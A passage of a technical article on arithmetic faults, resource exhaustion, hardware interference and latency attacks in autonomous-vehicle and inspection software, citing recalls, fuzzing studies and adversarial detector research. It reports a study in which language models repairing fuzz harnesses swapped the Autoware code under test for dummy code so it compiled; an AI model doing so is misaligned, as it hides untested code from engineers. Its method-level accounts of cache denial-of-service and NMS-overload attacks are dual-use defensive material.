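The best-known accident of this kind is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. According to the official inquiry board, software in the rocket's navigation unit converted a floating-point value related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had written the code for Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5 the value was too large, the conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

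The developers knew that seven variables could overflow in this way. They protected only four of them, partly to keep the computer's load below 80%. The calculation that failed was not needed after lift-off.

In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that a software counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put each unit into fail-safe mode. If all four main units had been started at the same time, the aircraft could lose all its AC power at once, even in flight. The agency ordered operators to switch the power off periodically. The 248-day limit matches that of a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 248.55 days.

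An inspection computer that counts milliseconds in a signed 32-bit integer reaches the limit after 24.9 days. If it uses that clock to time the reject gate, the gate could misfire in the fourth week after every restart, and a two-week acceptance test would miss the error. Starting the counter just below its limit makes the overflow happen during the test. Linux does this with one of its counters, which overflows five minutes after the computer starts.

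### Which flaws a deployed system can reach

A team that compares its software with a vulnerability database may find dozens of entries, many of which can't affect a finished product. For example, Default436352 (2025), in *pytorch PyTorch version*, reported that max pooling in one version of PyTorch crashes with a floating-point exception if the stride is zero. The stride is the length of the steps in which pooling slides a window across an image. The designer chooses it, and the model file stores it as a constant. A model with a stride of zero would crash on its first image, so nobody would ship it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-2953* (2025) records that an attack requires local access, and VulDB's *PyTorch 2.6.0+cu124 torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d denial of service* (2025) marks the flaw as disputed.

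Other entries concern functions used only in training. Red Hat's *Floating point exception (core dumped) in `convolution_backward`* describes a crash in an operator that calculates gradients and that a detector in a car doesn't call. The crash occurs with a stride of 65,534 and a spacing of 536,870,912 between the sampled points. Rapid7's *Debian* (2025) lists a flaw in a PyTorch training loss and adds that the flaw's "real existence" is still in doubt.

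A third group of errors requires a manipulated model file. ONNX Runtime's *security fix for transpose optimizer* concerns a model whose array dimensions cause a division by zero while the software prepares it to run. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an older case from TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, in which a model could set a block size to zero. Someone who can replace a car's model could also install one that ignores pedestrians, so the real protection is a digital signature on the file. The risk is greater on a server that accepts models from its users. GCVE's *CWE-369* describes how an uploaded file could crash Ollama, a program that serves language models.

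The objection therefore holds for many published flaws, but not where the dangerous value comes from the scene, the network's own calculations or the hardware. A model that divides by the number of detected objects may divide by zero when the road is empty. GridSample's positions come from the network, so they change with every image. GitLab's TensorFlow list describes a simple one-layer model that works normally but crashes if one dimension of its input is zero. This can happen without an attacker when one network finds parts and a second examines a cut-out of each, because a frame without parts can give the second network a batch of size zero.

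Hardware can supply a bad value too. ONNX Runtime's *Fix Flash and Lean attention split heuristics* corrects code that divided by the number of processing units the GPU reports and assumed that number was never zero. In another forum thread, *Pytorch crashes during tensor multiplication using dtype = float32*, a user multiplied two ordinary 5 × 5 matrices on an old AMD processor and got an integer division by zero. The same multiplication worked with 64-bit numbers. This is only one user's report, but nobody could have predicted the crash by reading the application's code, so the team has to run the exact software it will deploy on the exact hardware it will use.

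| Flaw | Dangerous value | Where it comes from | Reachable in a fixed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch max pooling | Stride of zero | Constant in the model | No |
| PyTorch convolution gradient | Extreme stride and spacing | Training code | No |
| TensorFlow NMS | Negative box limit | Usually a constant | Only if the application calculates the limit |
| ONNX Runtime model preparation | Unexpected array dimensions | Model file | Only if someone can change the file |
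| ONNX Runtime integer division | Zero divisor | Constant or image data | Yes, if it depends on the image |
| ONNX Runtime GridSample | NaN or huge position | The network's calculations | Yes, if the model uses the operator |

Severity scores don't settle the question. CIRCL's record gives the NMS flaw 2.1 out of 10 under an older scoring system and 5.5 under a newer one, and neither depends on how a particular car sets the box limit. A team can decide for itself in six steps:

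1. List the exact version of every library, and export the list of operators from the model as it runs on the device. The conversion and optimisation tools may have added, merged or replaced some.
2. Set aside flaws in operators that neither the model nor the surrounding program calls. Check the image decoders and conversion tools separately, since they don't appear in the model.
3. For each remaining flaw, find the value that triggers it and trace it back to its source, which may be a constant, a settings file, a sensor, a calculation or the hardware.
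4. If the value is a constant, confirm that it is safe and sign the file. If it varies, find the line of code that limits it. A belief that the camera never sends such a value doesn't count as a limit.
5. Try to trigger the flaw on the target device, through the same entrance that real data uses. A crash proves that it is reachable, but the absence of a crash proves little.
6. Install the fix or add a check if the flaw is reachable or the answer is uncertain. Otherwise, write down why it isn't, and repeat the steps when the model, a library or the hardware changes.

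The last step matters because a later software version can replace a safe constant with a variable. For example, if the car's software starts lowering the NMS box limit when the computer is busy, a mistake in that calculation could make the limit negative, and a flaw the team had rightly set aside would become reachable.

### Arithmetic errors in driving software

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of the errors outside the libraries. It classifies 499 bugs that developers had fixed in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Of these, 53 crashed the program and three made it hang. The study attributes 29 of the bugs to incorrect numerical calculations, and only one of those crashed the program. Most of the others caused wrong speeds, paths or turns, or other faulty behaviour.

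The count of one crash among the 29 numerical bugs is probably too low, because a division by zero that developers fixed by adding a check could well have been classed as a missing condition check, a category with 20 bugs and five crashes. Memory errors caused crashes far more often, in 10 of 15 cases. The bug reports rarely recorded whether a crash would have affected a car on the road. Still, searching only for crashes would have missed 28 of the 29 numerical bugs.

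Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended this work to 1,331 fixes in the same two systems. Developers added a missing condition 147 times, corrected memory handling 30 times and changed a data type 28 times. The study doesn't count arithmetic crashes separately, and it covers only fixes within a single file. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in a third driving system, openpilot. That study sorts the bugs by the part of the system they affect, such as the interface to a particular car model, so it doesn't show how many were arithmetic.

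Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 185 Autoware packages and found 2,274 validation checks. Most, 1,789, test whether a value is within a range or past a threshold. Only six test whether a number is valid, and 22 test whether data is missing or too old. Range checks don't necessarily stop NaN. For example, "if the speed is above 50, set it to 50" leaves NaN unchanged because the comparison "NaN is above 50" is false.

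### Searching for errors nobody has reported

*Checks on inputs and shapes* come first because they also protect the finished system. The program can check that each incoming frame has the expected width, height, number of channels and data type, and that no dimension is zero. It should multiply sizes as 64-bit integers and compare the product with a limit before reserving memory. Pixels stored as whole numbers can't be NaN, so a test for NaN and infinity is more useful on the network's output, where a few hundred boxes take almost no time to check. The system should treat a frame that fails as a missing result, and can then react as it would to any other missed deadline.

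*Sanitizers* are compiler options that add checks to a test version of the program. AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports signed overflow and whole-number division by zero at the line where they occur. In the Clang compiler, its standard set leaves out the checks for unsigned overflow, floating-point division by zero and sign-changing conversions, so developers have to switch these on separately. Without the check for sign-changing conversions, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer could miss the conversion that turned TensorFlow's negative box limit into a huge one. On x86 Linux, a test program can also make the processor raise an error when it produces an infinity or NaN, which shows where a silent error began.

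A sanitized program often runs at half speed or less, so it is unsuitable for testing whether the software meets its deadlines. Sanitizers find errors only in code that the test executes, and GPU code needs its own tools.

*Static analysis* examines source code without running it, so it can cover code that tests never reach. For arithmetic errors, a useful search lists every integer division by a variable, every multiplication that sets a memory size, and every conversion from floating-point to integer or from signed to unsigned. The list will be long and many entries will be harmless, so the questions about reachability help decide which ones to test.

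*Fuzzing* runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers change existing inputs slightly and keep the changed inputs that reach new code. For the inspection line, an engineer might write a small test program, called a harness, that passes a generated image header and a few pixels to the function that receives camera data. Good starting inputs include an empty image, an image one pixel wide, a batch of zero images and sizes on either side of 2³¹. Every input that causes a crash should become a permanent test.

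### What recent fuzzing studies found

Random images mostly exercise the operators in one model, so testing the software that runs models requires varying the models too. *Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for PaddleInference, which runs the models in Apollo, and TensorRT, Nvidia's equivalent, which Autoware uses. Earlier tools built test models out of individual operators, but these models often couldn't run in a driving system because they accepted only one input or one type of sensor.

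Scalpel splits the models in Apollo and Autoware into components, such as those that extract features, combine camera and lidar data, or produce the outputs. It swaps operators inside these components, reassembles them into new models and runs each model twice on real driving data, once in the software used for training and once in the software used in the car. A crash, a NaN or a clear difference between the two results indicates a bug. Scalpel then selects components and operators more often if they have exposed bugs before.

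In Apollo, the method found 16 crashes and 21 cases of NaN or inconsistent results, and developers confirmed 10 of the crashes. In Autoware, it found nine crashes and 16 cases of NaN or inconsistent results. The causes of the Apollo crashes included faulty optimisation, unimplemented functions, incompatible arguments and too little memory. Software made for vehicles therefore still contains such faults, but these counts don't measure how often a car's software would crash, because the models were new combinations that no car was running. The method is most useful to a team about to change its model or inference software, because it can test variations close to the planned one.

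Fuzzing can also target the whole driving system. *DriveFuzz* (2022) varied traffic, pedestrians and weather in a simulator and measured how well the car drove, so it could detect faults that didn't crash the program. It found 17 bugs in Autoware, and an attacker who controlled only things outside the car could reliably trigger 15 of them. A vehicle or pedestrian could trigger some by approaching from behind or the side and moving to within a metre of the front bumper. One apparent steering fault was in the simulator, which had applied Autoware's commands incorrectly, so a team should reproduce a failure outside the simulator before changing the car's software.

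Haque and colleagues tried to automate the step between static analysis and fuzzing. They selected 740 places in Autoware where outside data might reach a weakness, and asked two language models to write a harness for each. Including comparison runs, this produced 3,700 sets of test code. They compiled these against the real Autoware code with sanitizers on, returned compiler errors to the models for repair, and fuzzed whatever compiled.

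None of the 740 weaknesses was confirmed. At the first attempt, 64% of the better model's harnesses compiled, compared with 6% of the other model's. Missing or wrongly connected dependencies caused about 80% of the initial compilation failures. After repair, all of the better model's harnesses compiled, but largely because the repairs replaced the Autoware code under test with a dummy version. All 37 crashes came from dummy code.

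This result can't show that the 740 places are safe, because most of the tests never reached them. Both models were open-weight and ran locally, and a stronger model might connect more of the code correctly. A team should check that each harness, whoever wrote it, executes the real function before counting an hour of fuzzing without a crash as evidence of safety. One simple test is to put a known error, such as a division by zero, into a test copy of that function and see whether the fuzzer finds it.

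## Keeping one onboard computer within its memory, bandwidth and heat limits

A single bad value can cause a division by zero, but other failures build up over thousands of ordinary frames, each of which leaves the computer with slightly less memory or storage, or slightly further behind in processing them. Even a program that stays within its own limits can slow down when other programs on the same chip compete with it for the cache, memory or graphics processor (GPU).

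### Memory leaks and fragmentation

A program leaks memory when it reserves space, for example for the track of a passing car, and never releases it. Suppose the car's perception software leaks 3 MB a minute on a computer with 4 GB (4,096 MB) to spare. The memory lasts for

4,096 / 3 ≈ 1,365 minutes

or about 23 hours. An eight-hour test would use up only 1.4 GB and show no symptoms. A private car may never reach the limit if its computer shuts down after every trip, but a robotaxi or an inspection PC that runs all week will.

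When Linux runs out of memory, it usually kills one of the processes that use the most. That may well be the detector, even if the memory leak is in the program that writes the logs. On Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers common in robots and smart cameras, the processor and the GPU share memory, so a leak in any program also leaves less for the neural network.

A test can reveal a leak long before the crash. This leak adds 360 MB in two hours, which stands out if the program's memory use is otherwise flat. Dividing the remaining memory by the leak rate gives the time to failure. If the team can't find the cause, it can restart the program on a schedule, when the car is parked or between shifts.

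Fragmentation can stop a program even when plenty of memory is free, because the free memory is split into pieces that are too small. For example, a program that keeps reserving and releasing memory for image cut-outs of different sizes may have 600 MB free, but in pieces of no more than 40 MB. A request for a 50 MB block to hold eight Full HD images would then fail. Ordinary programs seldom have this problem, because the operating system can join scattered pieces into one range of addresses. It is more likely in the memory pools that machine-learning libraries manage themselves, and with camera hardware that needs one physically continuous block. Programs can avoid it by reusing blocks of a fixed size.

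### Full and worn-out storage

Ford recalled about 200,000 vehicles in 2025 because log files could fill the storage of the infotainment module, which also displays the rear-view camera image. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V442* (2025), the storage could fill because short trips interrupted the routine that compresses the logs. The system could then fail to write a configuration file and lock up, leaving the camera image blank or still on the screen after the driver had finished reversing. Ford counted 1,326 warranty claims that might be related.

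A long test drive would probably have missed this fault, because the logs grew when the car was switched off too soon. A team needs to test many short runs as well as a few long ones. It can also keep the logs in a separate storage area and delete the oldest when that area is full, so they can't take space from the configuration files. Ford's remedy required a visit to a dealer, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V442* (2026) shows that 109,643 of 200,237 vehicles had received it by July 2026, ten months after Ford began notifying owners.

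Storage can also wear out, because flash memory survives a limited number of erasures. Older Tesla Model S and Model X cars had an 8 GB flash device rated for about 3,000 erasures per block. NHTSA's *EA20003 Close Resume* (2024) calculates that at 1.4 erasures a day the device would last only five to six years. Its failure disabled the touchscreen, and with it the rear-view image, the defogging controls and some of the warning sounds for Autopilot. Tesla confirmed that every unit would eventually fail. It disputed that this was a safety defect but recalled the cars in 2021.

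Restarting a computer doesn't restore worn-out flash, so the designer needs to limit how much is written each day. An 8 GB device erased 1.4 times a day rewrites about 11 GB daily, but to last 15 years it could rewrite only about 4.4 GB, including the extra writing that flash devices do internally. A developer who turns on detailed logging to investigate a rare fault can easily exceed that limit.

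### Queues and the latest frame

If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the detector can process only 28, a queue that keeps every frame grows by two frames a second and holds 120 after a minute. A new frame then waits 120/28 = 4.3 seconds to be processed. In that time a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 64 m, so the detector's results show the road as it looked from 64 m back. The detector still produces 28 results a second, each correct for its frame, so a monitor that checks only accuracy and frame rate would show almost nothing wrong.

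The alternative is a latest-frame buffer, which holds a single waiting frame and replaces it whenever the camera delivers a new one. The model always takes the newest complete frame and never sees the ones in between. For Full HD colour images of 6.2 MB each, the two designs compare like this:

| | Queue after 1 minute | Queue after 5 minutes | Latest-frame buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames waiting | 120 | 600 | 1 at most |
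| Memory for waiting frames | 0.75 GB | 3.7 GB | 6 MB |
| Wait before processing | 4.3 s | 21 s | 33 ms at most |
| Frames skipped | None | None | 2 in 30 |

The queue would use up the 4 GB of spare memory in less than six minutes. Even if the model sped up to 32 frames a second, it would need another minute to clear a backlog of 120 frames, because new frames would keep arriving.

Skipping frames can also make speed estimates wrong. When the model misses a frame, the next one shows objects after 67 ms of movement instead of 33 ms. A tracker that assumes a constant interval would calculate twice the real speed, so it must use the time when the camera took each frame. Long gaps are worse. Pham, Costa and colleagues note in *ADPerf* that a driving system working at 10 frames a second drops any frame that takes more than 100 ms, and that several drops in a row leave it without a current view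 of the traffic. When they altered lidar scans so that obstacle detection took up to 11.5 ms longer on average, the percentage of dropped frames rose by 9% and the predicted paths of other road users changed significantly. A latest-frame buffer stops old frames from queuing up, but a computer that is much too slow will still leave long gaps between results.

One buffer at the model's input isn't enough if frames can queue elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues point out that delays or floods can fill the buffers of the camera software and the network, which then pass stale images to the controller. ROS 2, the messaging software that Autoware uses, keeps up to ten messages per connection in a common configuration. At 28 frames a second, a full queue adds 357 ms, about four times the 87 ms of slack in the car's braking budget. The software should check each frame's age just before using it and discard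 the frame if it is too old.

An inspection line needs a short queue with a limit rather than a latest-frame buffer, because each image shows a different part and skipping one would let that part pass unchecked. If the model takes 80 ms per part, an image with 11 others ahead of it would be finished after 960 ms, past the 950 ms deadline. The queue should therefore hold no more than 11 images, and the gate should reject any part whose image doesn't fit. If this happens often, the belt is too fast for the model.

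### Heat and power limits

Thermal throttling lowers a chip's clock speed when it gets too hot, to prevent damage. Suppose the detector takes 30 ms per frame at full speed, just fast enough to keep up with the camera's 30 frames a second. If the clock drops to 75% of full speed and the computation slows in proportion, each frame takes 40 ms. The detector then processes only 25 frames a second, and the queue of waiting frames grows by five every second. A short test on a cool bench won't reveal this because the chip and its housing take time to warm up.

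If throttling doesn't cool a chip enough, the chip shuts down. Ford recalled 849,310 vehicles in 2026 because their infotainment module could reach 105 °C and shut down for up to five minutes, leaving the driver without the rear-view image. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V124* (2026), the module sat close to heating ducts and the audio unit. Ford found the problem in data sent by connected cars and knew of no related warranty claims, possibly because the screen worked again before anyone reached a dealer. The remedy is software that warns the driver and cools the cabin automatically.

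Small computers also have a power limit, which can slow several models running at once even when the chip is cool. The experiments in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) moved from a Jetson Orin Nano to a Jetson Orin AGX so that power wouldn't be the limiting factor. The AGX can draw up to 50 W, twice as much as the Nano. A team that develops on the larger board and ships the smaller one may therefore measure inference times that the product can't match.

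The simplest precaution is to fix the clock at a speed the cooling can sustain on the hottest day and to base all deadlines on that speed. This sacrifices some performance in cool weather but makes timing much easier to predict. The software can also drop less important work, such as the passengers' display, as the temperature rises.

### How programs on separate cores slow each other down

Giving the detector its own processor core keeps other programs from taking its processor time. But several cores usually share the largest cache and the connection to main memory. Chips keep recently used data in caches because main memory is much slower than a core.

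Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, measured how much one program can slow another through these shared parts. On one core of a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer, they ran a "victim" program that kept reading data small enough to fit in the shared cache. On the other three cores, they ran attacking programs that kept writing to arrays too large for the cache. The victim took up to 346 times as long as it did alone. The attacking programs needed no special privileges and had no access to the victim's core or memory.

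The slowdown comes from a small part of the cache called the writeback buffer. When a program writes to data that isn't in the cache, the cache fetches that data and makes room by sending older, changed data back to main memory. The outgoing data waits in the buffer. If the buffer is full, the cache stops accepting requests from every core, even for data it already holds, and an access that normally takes a few processor cycles can take hundreds. Bechtel and Yun identified the buffer by simulating different chip designs, and also found that hardware that loads data in advance worsens the blocking.

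Giving each core its own part of the cache reduced the share of the victim's requests that missed the cache from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the victim was slowed about as much as before. The cores still shared the writeback buffer.

The figure of 346 is an extreme case, because the victim did little except use the shared cache. A control program that works mostly on data in its core's private cache should slow down much less. The slowdown also depends on the hardware. In the same experiment, two boards with older Cortex-A7 cores hardly slowed down. A more complex Cortex-A15 slowed considerably even when the neighbours only read data, which had little effect on the simpler cores. Bechtel and Yun (2020), in *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, found that the speed of main memory also greatly affects the slowdown, and strengthened their attacks by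 exploiting how a chip maps addresses to memory.

Nvidia's Orin, a newer chip for vehicles and robots, separates programs better. The version used in *ROSGuard* (2025) has 12 cores in three clusters of four, and each cluster has its own shared 2 MB cache. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) tested image-processing programs on an Orin alongside memory-intensive programs. The image-processing programs slowed down far more when a memory-intensive program ran in the same cluster than when it ran in another. If it ran in another cluster and its data fitted in that cluster's cache, they had no measurable slowdown. Giving the braking software its own cluster is therefore a simple way to protect it, although any cores it doesn't need stand idle.

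Dividing the cache within a cluster worked less well on Orin than on a simpler chip. Two of the divisions tested made the image-processing program slower than it was with an undivided cache, probably because having less cache slowed it more than having a private share helped.

### Competition with and for the graphics processor

The GPU often reads from the same main memory as the processor cores, and a neural network can keep it reading continuously. *Ripple* (2026) measured the effect on Nvidia's GB10, where the GPU and cores share a nominal 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The cores could read about 150 GB/s while the GPU worked on data in its own cache, but only about 85 GB/s when the GPU's data no longer fit in that cache. In another test, the average time for a single memory access rose from 126 to 284 ns. A program that did only calculations kept its full speed, so the cores themselves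 hadn't slowed down.

A program that normally spends half its time waiting for memory would take about 1.6 times as long if each wait grew by that factor. The same slowdown would add 125 ms to the 200 ms that the section on deadlines budgeted for the car's detection, tracking and planning. That is more than the 87 ms of slack, so the car could brake too late if its budget was measured on an otherwise idle computer.

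Programs can also compete for the GPU itself and for the processor cores that prepare its work. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) ran increasing numbers of copies of an image classifier at once on an Orin Nano. As the number grew, so did the total time per image spent starting work on the GPU and resuming interrupted processor threads. A faster GPU wouldn't have removed this delay, because the processor cores had to prepare the GPU's work and only three of them were available for heavy loads. Small models may not compete at all. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, four processes running ResNet18, a small classifier, on an Orin AGX left so much of the GPU unused that they didn't interfere with one another.

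One remedy is to let only one program use the GPU at a time. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) describes software for the older Jetson AGX Xavier that intercepts each program's GPU requests and makes them wait while another program is using the GPU. Two of its strategies isolated the programs completely, but performance fell for software such as ONNX Runtime, which normally keeps the processor and the GPU busy together and had to pause more often. The method doesn't prevent the processor and the GPU from competing for memory.

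### Remedies and their costs

*Reserving memory at start-up* makes a shortage appear while the car is parked. The program requests all the memory it will ever need before it reports that it is ready, and afterwards only reuses that space. Many libraries reserve memory only when they first need it, so the program should also process a few images of the largest permitted size during start-up. The drawback is that some memory sits unused most of the time. A library that keeps requesting more memory can still cause a leak, so each program also needs its own limit to ensure that, for example, a leaking logger fails without crashing the detector.

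*Memory-bandwidth quotas* limit how much data each core may move in a short period. MemGuard, an addition to Linux, counts each core's memory traffic and pauses the core when it has used its quota, typically until the next millisecond begins. With a quota of 500 MB/s, a core that writes at 5 GB/s uses up its quota in 0.1 ms and then waits 0.9 ms, even if no other core needs the memory. Bechtel and Yun reduced this waste by setting a high quota for reading and a low one for writing. This stopped their write attacks and slowed ordinary programs less, because those usually depend more on reading. *ROSGuard* applies quotas to ROS 2 programs on Orin. These quotas pause only processor cores, so they can't limit a GPU that takes most of the bandwidth.

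*Real-time priorities* let urgent software interrupt less urgent software on the same core. They add almost no overhead, but they don't control programs on other cores or the order in which memory handles requests. A high-priority program stuck in a loop can also keep everything else on its core from running, including the program meant to detect the problem.

*Hypervisor partitions* divide one computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system, cores and memory. If the entertainment system leaks memory or crashes, the driving software keeps running. But each operating system takes up memory, and one partition usually can't borrow what another isn't using. Bechtel and Yun assumed the computer already separated cores and memory this way, so a hypervisor that does only this wouldn't stop their attack.

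*Worst-case timing analysis* tries to prove an upper limit on how long a program can take. Yano and Azumi warn that this limit is usually too high to be useful, and that sharing memory raises it further. Suppose a control step makes 100,000 memory accesses, one after another. At the access times measured on the GB10, they would take 13 ms if the step ran alone and 28 ms beside a busy GPU. If the analyst can prove only that each access takes less than a microsecond, the schedule must reserve 100 ms, which would leave most of the computer idle to cover a case that may never occur.

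Many teams will therefore have to rely on measurement. They can run the real software on the target chip while programs on the other cores and the GPU read and write memory as fast as possible, then set the time limit at the slowest result plus a margin. This limit may still be too low, but the test is far more informative than one on an idle computer, and the read and write loops that Bechtel and Yun published take only a few lines of code.

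### Freedom from interference

These remedies are meant to achieve what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one component can't spread to another and make it violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard covers three ways this can happen: one program takes another's processing time, damages its memory, or sends it wrong or late messages. A carmaker may develop the music player less strictly than the brakes only if it can show that the music player can't disturb them. Otherwise, it has to develop both to the stricter level, which costs more.

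Ford's recall of more than a million vehicles, by Automotive Dive's count, shows what happens without this separation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V315*, Ford traced frozen and missing rear-view images to infotainment software that performed some wireless operations in the wrong order, which could reset the whole module. Ford knew of 232 warranty claims in North America and one alleged minor crash. The update corrects the order, but if the camera image still depends on the same module, another fault in the wireless software could interrupt it again.

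Toyota found a timing problem in the parking computers of about a million vehicles. If something interrupted the computer while it was drawing the first image, the rear view could freeze for up to 1.8 seconds. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744* (2025), this happened only if the driver shifted into reverse 0.7 to 2.6 seconds after switching on and two further events fell within narrow limits. A second fault occurred if the computer lost power while saving the camera's alignment data. The computer saved this data twice in the first 12.5 seconds, taking 23 ms each time, so a power loss at a random moment in that period would interrupt a save about once in 270 cases. Ordinary testing is unlikely to produce either fault, but testers can deliberately interrupt the drawing or cut the power at those moments.

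After a reset, a computer also needs time to become useful again. In 2026 Tesla recalled 218,868 cars because the rear-view image could be missing for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) gives no cause beyond "a certain software configuration". Tesla sent a fix over the air one day after its engineers learned of the problem. The recovery time in a safety requirement should run until the first usable image or detection, because the cameras may not deliver anything until well after a program reports that it is running.

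None of these filings lists a memory leak as a cause, perhaps because a restart clears the memory and most of the evidence. The closest case to a perception system running out of capacity is another Ford recall, of SUVs whose camera computer could overload while tracking many moving vehicles and pedestrians. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026), Ford said the overload could reset the computer and interrupt the rear-view image and some driver-assistance functions. Repeated resets could disable both the image and the functions until the car went to a dealer. Ford's filing lists 339,619 vehicles, while a letter from NHTSA (2026) gives 254,640.

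Ford's engineers examined the fault in spring 2025 but couldn't reproduce it reliably. They found 0.9 cases per 1,000 among 2025 Lincoln Aviators and concluded that the risk didn't justify a recall. But the failures were concentrated in dense cities and among chauffeur-driven cars, which spend far more time in heavy traffic than most (WardsAuto, 2026). Ford reopened the case in March 2026 after further talks with NHTSA. It had no reports of crashes or injuries. Ford suspects that an unknown feature of certain vehicle configurations also contributes to the fault.

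The new software is meant to prevent resets when the number of tracked objects reaches the computer's limit. Restarting alone would help little, because the vehicle would still be on the same crowded street and the computer could overload again.

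## Limiting the work a single camera frame can cause

Ford's camera computers could overload in ordinary city traffic because each additional vehicle or pedestrian gave them more to track. The neural network in a typical detector takes about as long for an empty road as for a crowded one, but the steps after it take longer when it reports more objects. An engineer can limit this extra time by capping the number of objects that enter each step, whether they are real or come from a latency attack. But a cap low enough to guarantee that processing finishes on time may also discard real pedestrians.

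### Why more objects mean more work

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides non-maximum suppression (NMS) into four tasks: discarding boxes with low confidence, sorting the rest, calculating how much each pair overlaps and deleting the duplicates. Doubling the number of boxes doubles the work of discarding low-confidence boxes but roughly quadruples the work of calculating overlaps. *Overload* also found that the running time depends almost entirely on how many boxes enter NMS, rather than how many survive it.

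On a graphics processor (GPU), the time taken by non-maximum suppression (NMS) grows more slowly than the number of box pairs, because the chip compares many pairs at once. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi attacked the small detector YOLOv5s on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU. The attack increased the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to 19,000, and the number of pairs from about 5,000 to up to 180 million. NMS took 18 times as long, 30.7 ms instead of 1.7 ms.

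The tracker's work also grows with the number of boxes. For each frame, it predicts where every tracked object should be and compares each prediction with each new box, so 20 tracked objects and 20 boxes make 400 pairs. It then looks for the best overall matching, and with common methods the worst-case work of this step grows with the cube of the number of objects or boxes, whichever is larger. Many trackers do all this on the CPU, without the GPU's ability to compare thousands of pairs at once.

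False tracks make the tracker's work accumulate across frames, because a tracker keeps a lost object for a while in case it reappears, as a pedestrian who walks behind a van probably will. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that if at most *N* boxes reach the tracker per frame and it keeps unmatched tracks for *R* frames, the number of tracks can approach *R* × *N*, and the comparisons per frame can approach *R* × *N*². With 100 false boxes in each frame and a limit of 30 frames, the tracker can approach 3,000 tracks and 300,000 comparisons per frame, although no frame contains more than 100 boxes.

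The extra tracks also remain for up to 30 frames after the last false box. If the tracker counts frames instead of seconds, it takes longer to delete these tracks when it runs slowly.

### When a slower stage misses the deadline

Researchers usually report an amplification factor, which is the work or time under attack divided by the work or time for a comparable normal input. The factor for one stage can be far larger than the factor for the whole pipeline. By the formulas in the first section, if a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time *T* and an attack makes it take *A* times as long, the whole pipeline takes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long. The pipeline misses its deadline *D* only if *A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

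Suppose the car's detector and tracker together take 20 ms and must finish within 33 ms, before the next frame arrives. If NMS takes 5% of the time, or 1 ms, the deadline is safe until

*A* > 1 + (33/20 − 1)/0.05 = 14

The pipeline has 13 ms of slack, so NMS can grow from 1 ms to 14 ms before the result is late.

Measurements by Xia and colleagues allow the same calculation for three real detectors. They timed four attacks on each detector: Phantom Sponges, Overload, DetStorm and their own attack, Groundswell. The table compares the NMS slowdown needed to exceed 33 ms with the largest slowdown any of the four attacks produced.

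| Detector | Normal total | Normal NMS time | NMS slowdown needed | Largest NMS slowdown | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 15.2 ms | 1.7 ms | 11.5 times | 18 times | 41.4 ms |
| YOLOv8s | 12.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 14.5 times | 4.5 times | 18.8 ms |
| YOLOv11s | 15.3 ms | 1.6 ms | 12.1 times | 4.3 times | 20.9 ms |

Only the oldest detector missed the deadline. The newer two pass far fewer boxes to NMS, at most about 7,800 in these tests, so they finished well within the deadline even when the attacks produced as many boxes as they could.

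The formula applies when the stages run one after another. Many systems let the detector start on the next frame while the tracker processes the current one. A slower tracker then delays each result but doesn't reduce the frame rate until it becomes the slowest stage. After that, the frame rate falls in proportion to the tracker's speed, so the loss can be much larger than the formula predicts.

### What attacks have achieved on hardware, in simulators and on a vehicle

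Researchers have tested most latency attacks by feeding altered images directly to a computer. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira and colleagues (2023) showed that one fixed pattern, added to any image, could overload NMS with false objects. *Overload* reports a similar attack on a Jetson NX board that made YOLOv5s take about 13 times as long per image, up from about 16.4 ms to roughly 213 ms. On the RTX 3090, the same attack only doubled the total, from 15.2 to 31.0 ms. The two tests probably differed in other ways too, but an amplification factor measured on one computer clearly can't be applied to another.

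The attacks that exceeded 33 ms on the RTX 3090 were also easy to notice because each hid more than 60% of the real objects. When Xia and colleagues adjusted Groundswell so that 64% of the real objects remained, the total time fell to 24.0 ms. On this hardware, the attacker therefore had to choose between avoiding notice and causing a missed deadline.

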